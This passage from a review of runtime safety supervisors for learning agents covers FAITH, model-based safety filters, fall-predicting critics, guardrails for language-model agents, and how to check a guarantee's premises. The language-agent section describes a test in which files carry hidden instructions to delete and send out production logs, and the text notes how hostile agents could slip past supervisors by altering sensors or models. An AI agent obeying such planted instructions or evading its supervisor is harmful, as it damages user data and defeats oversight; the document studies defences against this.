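| Learned quadratic programme | 0% | 0% |

The comparison with the ordinary network is good evidence for the quadratic structure, since both were trained by reinforcement learning. The predictive filter's failure on the cart is suspicious because its model was exact and the noise affected only the proposals. By the old-plan argument, a filter with an invariant terminal set cannot lose feasibility under these conditions once it has a plan. The baseline probably lacked such a set or started from a state without a plan, so the results do not show that the learned filter is safer than a properly built predictive one. The learned filter's speed advantage is clearer, since it needed about 36 times fewer arithmetic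 operations per step on the pole task.

### FAITH

The supervisor in FAITH is a third network that corrects the proposed action directly, so the robot does not have to solve an optimisation problem at each step. Training minimises

‖u − u_agent‖² + λ × (predicted harm above the accepted level),

where λ grows during training until safety dominates. If no action passes the test, the same formula favours the action with the least predicted harm. A cart that a gust has pushed to p = 5, v = 3 would therefore brake fully, without a separate recovery controller. The task policy learns through this filter from the task reward alone.

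Zhang and colleagues use the theorem of Oh and colleagues to show that, with a perfect filter, this approach loses none of the return that a safe policy can achieve. They add that the result is "not a guarantee for the deployed controller", because discounting, the finite λ and learning errors make the trained filter only an approximation of a perfect one.

The simplest test of FAITH used a system like the cart, for which the best possible controller is known. The reward favoured positions outside the limits. FAITH stayed safe from every start where safety was possible, and its return was within 1% of the optimum. The result depended on the training method. When the researchers limited λ to a quarter of its usual maximum, almost every episode had a violation. When they left out the runs in which the backup policy acts alone, the safe share fell to 84% on average and varied widely between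 repetitions. In a version of Safety Gymnasium's Circle task, FAITH again had no violations in testing, while every baseline had some.

The main test used a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, which had to keep its whole body out of a marked region that could represent a person. In one task it followed walking commands. In the other it also received a push at the start. The barrier function in the comparison treats the robot as a point that moves at the commanded velocity, and a higher gain makes it less cautious. Each figure comes from 4,096 episodes:

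| Method | Safe when walking | Return | Safe when pushed | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 80.37% | 2428 | 21.53% | 123 |
| Barrier function, gain 0 | 99.95% | 2094 | 84.52% | 116 |
| Barrier function, gain 1 | 99.71% | 2362 | 78.56% | 117 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2365 | 85.45% | 80 |

FAITH had about two unsafe episodes when walking. A perfect supervisor would have had none, because the robot could always have stood still. FAITH's return was 8% higher than that of the best barrier function setting that was equally safe. Part of this gain may come from training, since the barrier function corrected a policy that had never trained with it.

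In the push task, FAITH's lead in safety is less than one percentage point and could be chance, but the robot's behaviour changed in a more interesting way. After a strong push, it gave up its balance and fell away from the protected region, which explains the lower return. A physical G1 did the same, with boxes in place of a person, but the researchers collected no statistics from the hardware tests.

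These numbers are for trained agents. At the start of training, the filter changes almost nothing, and the critic needs examples of violations to learn from. FAITH is therefore suited to training a supervisor in a simulator, since it does not protect a real robot early in learning.

### Training the filter inside a learned model

Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, aim to keep the agent safe during training. They fit a model made of seven neural networks to recorded steps and treat disagreement between the networks as a sign that the model is unreliable. They train the filter entirely inside this model, with a reward of 1 for every step that stays within both the constraints and the region where the model is reliable, and a large penalty for leaving either. For each state, the filter outputs a boundary that divides the possible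 actions in two, and the supervisor projects the agent's proposed action onto the permitted side.

The filter is deployed on the real system once further training no longer lengthens its simulated runs. It then supervises the agent for 40,000 steps. The data from these steps enlarge the reliable region, so the next filter can permit more actions.

The researchers tested the method on a cart that had to carry a balanced pole almost to the end of its track, and on a two-legged walker with 17 state variables. In each of ten repetitions on the cart, the agent failed at most once. On both systems, it failed at least a hundred times less often than three baselines: PPO-Lagrangian, a learned filter called DH-RL, and the same model-based learner without a filter. The unfiltered learner earned the highest returns.

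The failure counts exclude an initial phase of data collection without safety constraints, which took 30,000 steps for the cart and four million for the walker. The cart's data came from a stabilising controller, with a random action at every second step, and the walker's came from a partly trained walking agent. The method doesn't use these controllers afterwards, and data from another source could be used instead. It still needs a large dataset to start from, in place of a known safe set.

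The goal is also weaker than permanent safety. Because the noise has no upper bound, Eisele and colleagues aim for a high probability of staying safe over a limited number of steps. Even this carries over to the real system only if the model is accurate throughout the region classified as reliable. They checked two slices of the cart's state space and found every one-step error in that region below 0.01. This supports the method on the cart, but the unchecked parts of the region could still contain larger errors.

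### Predicting a fall

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) trains a critic to predict whether a four-legged robot will still be upright after the next H steps, a more modest target than the best possible margin. The labels come from recorded runs, so they depend on the policies used in those runs. A state may be labelled unsafe because the policy failed to recover from it, even though a better policy could have.

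The method combines the predictions of five critics, giving more weight to the pessimistic ones, and uses a formula to move the action in the direction that most improves the combined prediction. In simulations with noisy actions, pushes and uneven ground, the robot succeeded more often than with ordinary training or a learned barrier function. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. A 50-step horizon made the critics harder to train and too cautious on unfamiliar terrain.

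The critic predicted falls an average of 30 steps ahead on flat ground and 25 on uneven ground. But it classified 8.0% of unsafe episodes as safe on flat ground and 17.6% on uneven ground, even though the count used only the last five steps. The paper also reports an overall accuracy of about 60%, which is inconsistent with these error rates and the equally low false-alarm rate, so at least one of the definitions or figures must be wrong. A supervisor that misses falls at close to these rates reduces risk but does not enforce a constraint.

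### Guardrails for language-model agents

A language model that acts as an agent, by clicking on web pages or running commands, can also reach a state from which harm is unavoidable. Most guardrails for such agents classify single outputs and block the bad ones. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, from the groups of Andrea Bajcsy at Carnegie Mellon and Jaime Fernández Fisac at Princeton, instead train a safety critic and a fallback policy on the consequences of actions. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, build a supervisor from an agent's logs. The two translate the control problem as follows:

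| Part | Pandya and colleagues | Baheri and Wei |
|---|---|---|
| State | The agent's encoding of recent observations and actions | A short list of yes/no facts |
| Dynamics | A simulator | Transition probabilities estimated from logs |
| Failure set | A collision, or a shopping cart over budget | An irreversible harmful action |
| Backup | A learned fallback policy | Stop and hand over to a human |

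Pandya and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter language model on the discounted Bellman equation. In a driving simulation, the model read a text description of the road and chose to steer left, right or straight on. It reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs. A version with direct access to the car's position did so in 85.2%, and the best model without this fine-tuning, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, did so in 39.5%. The researchers also tested the critic by approving an action and then letting the fallback policy try to keep the car safe. When the fallback failed, the critic had flagged the action in only 56% of cases. In the rest, it overestimated the fallback's ability to recover, and this kind of error invalidates the proof.

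In the shopping test, the agent had to get the cart's total below $50 by removing at most five items before checkout. An agent that removes cheap items first can use up its five removals while the total is still too high. The trained model succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, but so did GPT-4o without that training, so the test is little evidence that the training helped.

In a third test, the guardrail advised a simulated driver, played by another language model, and the failure rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. When the driver followed only urgent advice, the rate fell from 67.8% to 57.1%. The guardrail's prompt already contained the correct manoeuvre, so the test measured its ability to persuade the driver more than its ability to find a safe action.

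### What remains of the proof

Baheri and Wei do prove a guarantee, for a much simpler description of the world. In their file-system test, the state records whether the agent is in a protected directory, may write there, has confirmation, and has already issued a destructive command. Let V_k(s) be the highest probability of harm within k further actions. It is 1 in unsafe states and 0 after a stop, and otherwise

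V_k(s) = max over permitted actions a, and over plausible probabilities q, of Σ q(s′) V_{k−1}(s′).

The plausible probabilities are those that the logs do not rule out at a chosen confidence level. The designer removes permitted actions until the value at the start is within a risk budget. If an action never appears in the logs for some state, it is assumed to have the worst possible outcome there, so the supervisor blocks it if it could lead to harm. A simpler supervisor treated the estimated probabilities as exact. It certified zero risk because the logs contained no accidents, and an adversarial agent then caused harm every time.

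Seven agents, six of them small open-weight language models, each ran 150 episodes under the same supervisor. In some episodes, a file contained hidden instructions to delete the production logs and send them out. The worst agent caused harm in 84.7% of its episodes without the supervisor, but no agent caused harm in any of the 1,050 supervised episodes. The largest model completed 55.3% of its tasks, the same as without the supervisor.

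Stopping is permitted in every state, so the supervisor always has a permitted action. The proof assumes that stopping is also safe, which is plausible for an agent that edits files. Pandya and colleagues point out that this assumption is false for an agent that steers a car, because refusing to act near an obstacle can cause a crash. Their fallback policy addresses this case, but nobody has proved that it keeps the car safe.

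The cart's position and speed determine what can happen next, but for a language-model agent, the designer has to assume that the recorded facts are enough to do this. Baheri and Wei test this assumption on the logs by checking whether earlier states help to predict the next one. When they deleted the fact about confirmation, the test detected a problem in four of the seven situations it could examine. Passing the test doesn't prove that the recorded facts are enough, because the next state may depend on something the test doesn't compare. The designer must also list every possible result of each action, and omitting even one breaks the guarantee. Pandya and colleagues avoid such a list by learning from a simulator, but they acknowledge that many agent tasks have no simulator with reliable safety outcomes.

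The file-system guarantee also falls short of permanent safety, because it only limits the probability of harm within ten executed actions to 5%. If the true risk were 5%, one task in twenty would end in harm.

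## How to judge whether the guarantee holds

A supervisor guarantees that, if certain premises hold, the system satisfies every constraint at every step, whatever the agent proposes. The proofs use no information about the agent, so they cover even a hostile agent that tries to cause a crash, as long as it can affect the system only through the actions it proposes. The guarantee does not cover an agent that can also alter the speed sensor's readings or overwrite the model.

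Anyone deciding whether to accept a supervisor should therefore examine the premises first, because a paper can prove its theorem correctly without checking them. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, describes the extreme case, in which a theorem assumes that some controller can keep the system safe and concludes that the system is safe. Kim's counterexample is a vehicle that touches a wall while moving towards it at the speed of light. Under the theorem's assumption, the vehicle counts as safe, although no brakes could stop it.

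Eight premises need checking:

| Premise | Sign of failure during operation | Test before acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| The system starts in a safe state | The supervisor's first problem has no solution | Solve that problem before giving the agent control |
| The error bound is correct | A measured state differs from its prediction by more than the bound | Compare predictions with recorded steps, including extreme conditions |
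| The supervisor knows the state | Sensors disagree, or the estimate jumps | Compare the estimate with a more accurate instrument |
| The terminal set is invariant | The problem has no solution, although it had one a step earlier | Search the set for a state that no allowed action keeps there |
| The solver finishes in time | Missed deadlines | Time the hardest problems on the machine's own computer |
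| The limits hold between steps | A faster sensor records violations that the supervisor misses | Calculate the largest excursion within one step |
| The supervisor checks every action | An executed action differs from the supervisor's output | Send an unsafe action by every route to the actuators |
| The constraints capture the harm | Accidents or near misses without a violation | Check past accidents against the written constraints |

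If the optimization problem suddenly has no solution, the terminal set may still be sound. *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* notes that strict constraints often become infeasible in practice because of unmodelled dynamics or sensor noise.

### A wrong error bound

The safe start is the easiest premise to check, because the check takes one computation. The premise must hold again after every restart and after any shock larger than the bound.

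A wrong error bound is more dangerous because it can go unnoticed until the system is close to a limit. Suppose the designer of the cart's supervisor assumes that there is no disturbance, but the track slopes and adds 0.5 to the speed at every step. At p = 3, v = 2, the supervisor accepts a push of 2/3, the largest action that is safe on a level track:

| Step | Position | Speed | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
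| 0 | 3 | 2 | +2/3 |
| 1 | 5 | 3.17 | −1 |
| 2 | 8.17 | 2.67 | −1 |
| 3 | 10.83 | 2.17 | |

The cart passes the wall even though the software has no bug and the proof has no mistake. The measurement at step 1 shows that a premise was false, because the cart's speed is 3.17 and the model predicted 2.67. By then it is too late to stop before the wall, even if the slope ended there. An engineer who had first driven the cart slowly, far from the wall, would have seen the same difference after one step. With the correct bound, the supervisor would have required braking of at least 1/2 at step 0, and the cart would have stopped by p = 10.

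An engineer can detect a steady slope quickly from recorded data but can learn little about rare gusts. If 1,000 independent steps contain no disturbance above 0.5, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of steps would have one under the same conditions. The guarantee requires that no step has one, so the engineer also needs a physical argument for the bound, such as one based on the steepest slope on the track.

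For learned models, the reviewer has to check where the error bound comes from. According to Schoellig and colleagues, a Bayesian fit with a fixed list of terms gives overconfident bounds if the terms are wrong. The pendulum test of the predictive safety filter used such a fit, with the first, third and fifth powers of the angle. Gravity acts on a pendulum through the sine of the angle, which these powers can only approximate, and the standard deviation of the fit does not include the approximation error.

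The motion of other objects must also be bounded. In Kim's simulation of a robot among 20 moving obstacles, a supervisor reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 19.4% to 10.8%, so it helped but did not enforce the constraint. Kim attributes the remaining collisions to constraints that conflict when the robot's speed is limited, and to differences between the continuous theory and its step-by-step implementation.

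### Measurement, computing time and the gaps between steps

Most of the proofs assume that the measured state is exact. Suppose the cart is at p = 3, v = 2 on a level track, but the sensor reads v = 1.8. The supervisor then allows a push of 0.93 instead of 0.67, and the cart passes the wall by 0.8 even under full braking. To allow for measurement error, the supervisor must choose an action that is safe for every state consistent with the reading.

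The supervisor also has to finish computing before the next action is due. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2023), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Nonlinear Safety-Critical Optimal Control*, timed the planner of a four-legged robot in 1,000 random situations. It typically took about 0.67 seconds to produce a plan, but the slowest plan took 0.92 seconds. The planner would sometimes have missed a deadline based on the typical time.

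They also give a formula for what such a test proves. If an engineer times N situations drawn at random, then with confidence

1 − (1 − ε)^N

at most a fraction ε of all situations take longer than the slowest one observed. With N = 460 and ε = 0.01, the confidence is 99%. However, a supervisor that decides 20 times per second and is late in 1% of cases misses a deadline every five seconds on average. It therefore needs an action ready for that case, such as the next step of its stored plan.

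A supervisor that checks the state once per step can miss a violation between checks. Suppose a cart must stay at p ≤ 10 and each step lasts one second. If the cart is at p = 10 with a speed of 0.5 and brakes at 1 throughout the step, it is at p = 10 again one second later. Both measurements satisfy the constraint, but halfway through the step the cart was at 10.125. With accelerations of at most 1, the position between two measurements can never exceed the higher one by more than 1/8, so planning with the tighter limit p ≤ 9.875 prevents these violations. The margin shrinks with the square of the step length, and at ten steps per second it is only 0.00125.

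### Bypasses and missing constraints

The guarantee holds only if the supervisor checks every action before it reaches the actuators. A start-up routine or manual test mode may bypass the supervisor, or the software may pass actions straight through when the supervisor crashes. Relying on the agent to act safely in these cases is risky. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues trained agents to balance a simulated pendulum for a million steps while a supervisor replaced their unrecoverable actions. The agents learned from the replacements and received no penalty. In all 1,000 test runs, they proposed an unrecoverable action, on average after about 15 of the 500 steps. Agents penalized for such proposals during training made none in 1,000 runs, but a reviewer can't assume that this would hold outside the test conditions.

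The constraints may leave out something that matters. The rule p ≤ 10 does not protect a person who stands at p = 7, or a load that slides off when the cart brakes fully. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes a similar point about cars. Most driving supervisors check for collisions, road boundaries and whether a manoeuvre is feasible. A command can pass all these checks and still take the car into a restricted area, or leave it with too little of its budget to reach the next checkpoint.

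No calculation can show that a list of constraints is complete. Reviewing past accidents helps find missing ones, because each accident should violate some written constraint. This finds only the kinds of harm that have already happened, so people who know the machine and its surroundings also have to look for others.

### A probability per step or for the whole run

With noisy or learned dynamics, the guarantee usually comes with a probability, and the reviewer must find out what it refers to. Suppose the chance of a violation is 1 in 10,000 at each step, independently of the other steps. Over 50,000 steps, as many as each agent trained for in the suspension study, the expected number of violations is

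50,000 × 0.0001 = 5,

and the chance of having none is

0.9999^50,000 ≈ 0.7%.

A system that is 99.99% safe per step will therefore almost certainly violate a constraint during training. For a 99% chance of training without a violation, the chance of a violation at each step can be at most about 1 in 5 million.

If violations are not independent, the expected number is still five, but the chance of a clean run can be very different. For example, if violations always come in clusters of 50, only about one run in ten contains a cluster and the rest are clean. A designer can't rely on such clustering without evidence. Goodall and Belardinelli add up the violation probabilities of all steps. This sum is a valid upper limit on the chance of any violation, with or without independence, but at 1 in 10,000 per step it reaches 100% after 10,000 steps.

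Wabersich and Zeilinger define safety as satisfying every constraint at every step, forever, with at least a chosen probability. They also require the error bound to hold at all steps at once, with the same probability. A guarantee over infinite time is possible because the uncertainty is about the parameters of the true dynamics, which are fixed. If these parameters lie in the estimated range, the bound holds forever. No such guarantee is possible with fresh Gaussian noise at every step, as in the suspension study.

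A level of 95% then describes confidence in the model, not a failure rate of one run in twenty. If the model is wrong, every run may fail on every machine that uses it.

### Tests for recursive feasibility

Some supervisors have no proven terminal set, because nobody could compute one or because it would have made the problem too large. A designer can still test for recursive feasibility afterwards by searching for a counterexample, which is a state and a solution to the supervisor's problem at that state that leaves the next problem with no solution.

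To run this search, the designer has to express "has no solution" in equations. Farkas's lemma does this for linear inequalities. A set of them has no solution exactly when some non-negative multiples of them add up to a contradiction, such as 0 ≤ −1.

For example, the faulty cart supervisor that plans two steps ahead without a terminal set requires u ≤ 10 − p − 2v, and the brakes require −u ≤ 1. At p = 8, v = 2, the first inequality becomes u ≤ −2, and adding the two gives 0 ≤ −1, so no action satisfies both. The search treats the state, the action and the multipliers as unknowns. It could return p = 5, v = 3 and u = −1, because this action passes the supervisor's test and leads to p = 8, v = 2. If the solver proves that no action passing a supervisor's test leads to a state without a solution, that supervisor is recursively feasible, at least for the model. The proof can take a long time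 because the problem contains products of the multipliers and the state, which make it nonconvex.

Johan Löfberg's *Oops! I cannot do it again* (2012) builds a test on this lemma. The test searches over states, and the controller solves an optimisation problem in each one, so the search uses bilevel programming, in which one optimisation problem contains another. *Safety Verification of Implicitly Defined MPC Feedback Laws* (Holaza, Takacs and colleagues, 2015) shows how to verify whether a linear system under a predictive controller enters a given set of unsafe states. The method replaces the controller's problem with its optimality conditions, so it does not need to compute all the states the system can reach.

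Barrier functions can be tested in a similar way. The algorithm in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) first checks that every state in the proposed set satisfies the constraints, then checks the barrier condition under disturbances. It either verifies the function or returns a specific state where a check fails, which the designer can use to see what to change.

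*Stability analysis of Model Predictive Controllers using Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (Simon and Löfberg, 2016) applies a related method to a controller for a fighter aircraft's pitching motion. Simon and Löfberg removed the terminal set and confirmed that the controller still stabilised the aircraft at every horizon they tested, from 2 to 10 steps. The test assumes recursive feasibility, which they say must be tested first. It can also fail to confirm a stable controller. Another of their systems was stable from a horizon of 8, but the test confirmed this only from 21. An inconclusive result therefore doesn't prove a fault, but a valid counterexample to recursive feasibility does.

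A test that follows only the controller's own best action shows only the weaker kind of recursive feasibility, which is not enough for a learning agent. The search must therefore also treat the agent's proposed action as an unknown.

Akella and colleagues replace the search with random sampling, which works even on hardware whose equations nobody knows. They draw a situation at random, let the controller act for one step, and check whether the controller's problem has a solution before and after. Their formula for computing times applies here too, so 460 successes give 99% confidence that the step succeeds in at least 99% of situations. In experiments with a small wheeled robot sharing its space with another moving robot, all 460 samples succeeded, as did 5,000 more.

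They state that this does not prove recursive feasibility. The remaining 1% of situations may be near obstacles, where a learning agent spends much of its time and a hostile one would go deliberately. The sampling test also succeeded in every case for their four-legged robot, but that system was easy because its planning model lets the robot stay where it is and the obstacles do not move. A robot in a safe position can therefore always stay there safely.

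### What simulations without violations can show

A single violation in a simulation that respects the premises proves that something is wrong with the supervisor or its proof. Runs without violations are much weaker evidence that the guarantee holds. Kim points out that a system can succeed in a million trials and fail in the next, and that demonstrations typically use between 10 and 100 trials. At 95% confidence, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3% after 100 runs without a violation, and as high as 0.3% after 1,000. These figures apply only to runs drawn in the same way as the tests, so they do not cover a new or hostile policy.

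The choice of test system matters as much as the number of runs. Kim compared a supervisor built on a barrier function with a naive one that checks only the position one or two steps ahead:

| Simulated system | Naive supervisor: runs with a collision | Barrier function: runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that can stop instantly | 0% | 0% |
| Robot arm with directly controlled joint speeds | 0% | 0% |
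| Robot with inertia | 87–93% | 0–82%, depending on settings |

The two systems without inertia are a weak test of any supervisor, because doing nothing keeps them safe. For the robot with inertia, the cautious settings of the barrier function led to no collisions in 100 runs at each speed limit, while the most aggressive setting led to collisions in at least half the runs. Kim acknowledges that the collision-free runs do not prove the cautious settings valid.

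A simulator that uses the same model as the supervisor tests the software but not the error bound. A better test is to run the supervisor in a more detailed simulator, with delays and sensor noise. An opponent should choose both the proposed actions and the disturbances, because random ones rarely produce the worst sequence.

### Evidence from aircraft and robots

Engineers supervised untrusted controllers long before reinforcement learning became popular. In Lui Sha and colleagues' Simplex architecture, a complex controller normally runs the machine. As in model predictive shielding, a decision module switches to a simpler, verified controller if the next action would lead to a state from which the simpler one cannot guarantee safety. The simpler controller keeps control permanently in the traditional design, but Phan and colleagues' version returns control to the complex controller once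 a simulation predicts no further switch in the near future.

Aerospace engineers call such designs run time assurance, and *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) introduces safety filters under that name. The best-known example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which pulls a fighter aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. Fabara, of the US Air Force's 412th Test Wing, reports that 34 Air Force F-16s flew into terrain while under control between 1992 and 2004, killing 24 people. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and estimates that it can prevent 98% of these crashes.

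These rescues are strong evidence that a supervisor can save lives in routine use, but weaker evidence that one can safely supervise a learning agent. Calculating a failure rate requires the number of crashes that the system should have prevented but did not, as well as the number of rescues. Pilots also seldom fly towards the ground, so the system rarely has to act. An exploring agent may need correction every few steps, and each correction is another chance for a wrong premise to cause a failure.

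Trials with learning agents on heavy machines are recent and small. *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL* (Heydari Shahna, Kim and Mattila, 2026) tested a supervisor on a 6,000-kilogram mobile robot that drove to a goal on asphalt and soft ground. Every 50 milliseconds, the supervisor checked whether the last learned action had brought the robot closer to its goal, measured by a combination of distance, direction and speed. If it had not, a recovery controller took over until the robot had regained more progress than it had lost. Because the check comes after the action, the design has to ensure that the robot can recover from any single bad action.

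In 24 trials, the recovery controller took over eight times and returned control to the agent each time. Eight successes out of eight are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%, at 95% confidence. The researchers state that the trials do not verify the theorem's conditions for this robot, and that doing so would require justified error bounds and an allowance for errors in the estimated state. The trials therefore show that the switching works on a real robot, but not that the guarantee applies to that robot.

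*Layered Safety* (2026) reports experiments on four-legged and humanoid robots that combine a predictive planner with a fast filter. The filter uses a simplified model of the robot's motion, so the proof holds only if the legs follow the filter's commands closely enough. If the designer can't calculate how closely they follow, the paper suggests starting with cautious settings and adjusting them until the robot performs adequately. This is sensible engineering, but it doesn't prove that the legs follow the commands closely enough for the guarantee to hold.

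### Has the hard part only moved?

With a supervisor, the designer no longer has to prove that the agent is safe, but does have to prove that the model, the error bound and the constraints are right. A sceptic can object that this has not removed the difficulty, and the objection is largely right. The cart crashed on the sloping track because one number was wrong, and a better agent would not have corrected it.

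Defenders of supervisors reply that people can inspect these parts but can't inspect a learned policy. The cart's model has two equations and a bound on the disturbance. An engineer can read them, measure the track's slope and calculate the consequences. A policy network may have many thousands of weights, and no single weight corresponds to anything an engineer could measure on the track. Training also keeps changing the policy, but one check of the premises covers every policy that runs under the same supervisor.

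The reply is convincing for systems like the cart or the car suspension, whose equations fit on a few lines. It is much weaker when the supervisor relies on a neural network to estimate safety, as on the humanoid, because that network is no easier to inspect than the policy. Learned models with error bounds fall in between. The reviewer can read their assumptions, such as a limit on how quickly the dynamics change, but may have no way to confirm them. In every case, the reviewer can easily read the constraints but cannot tell from them which ones are missing.
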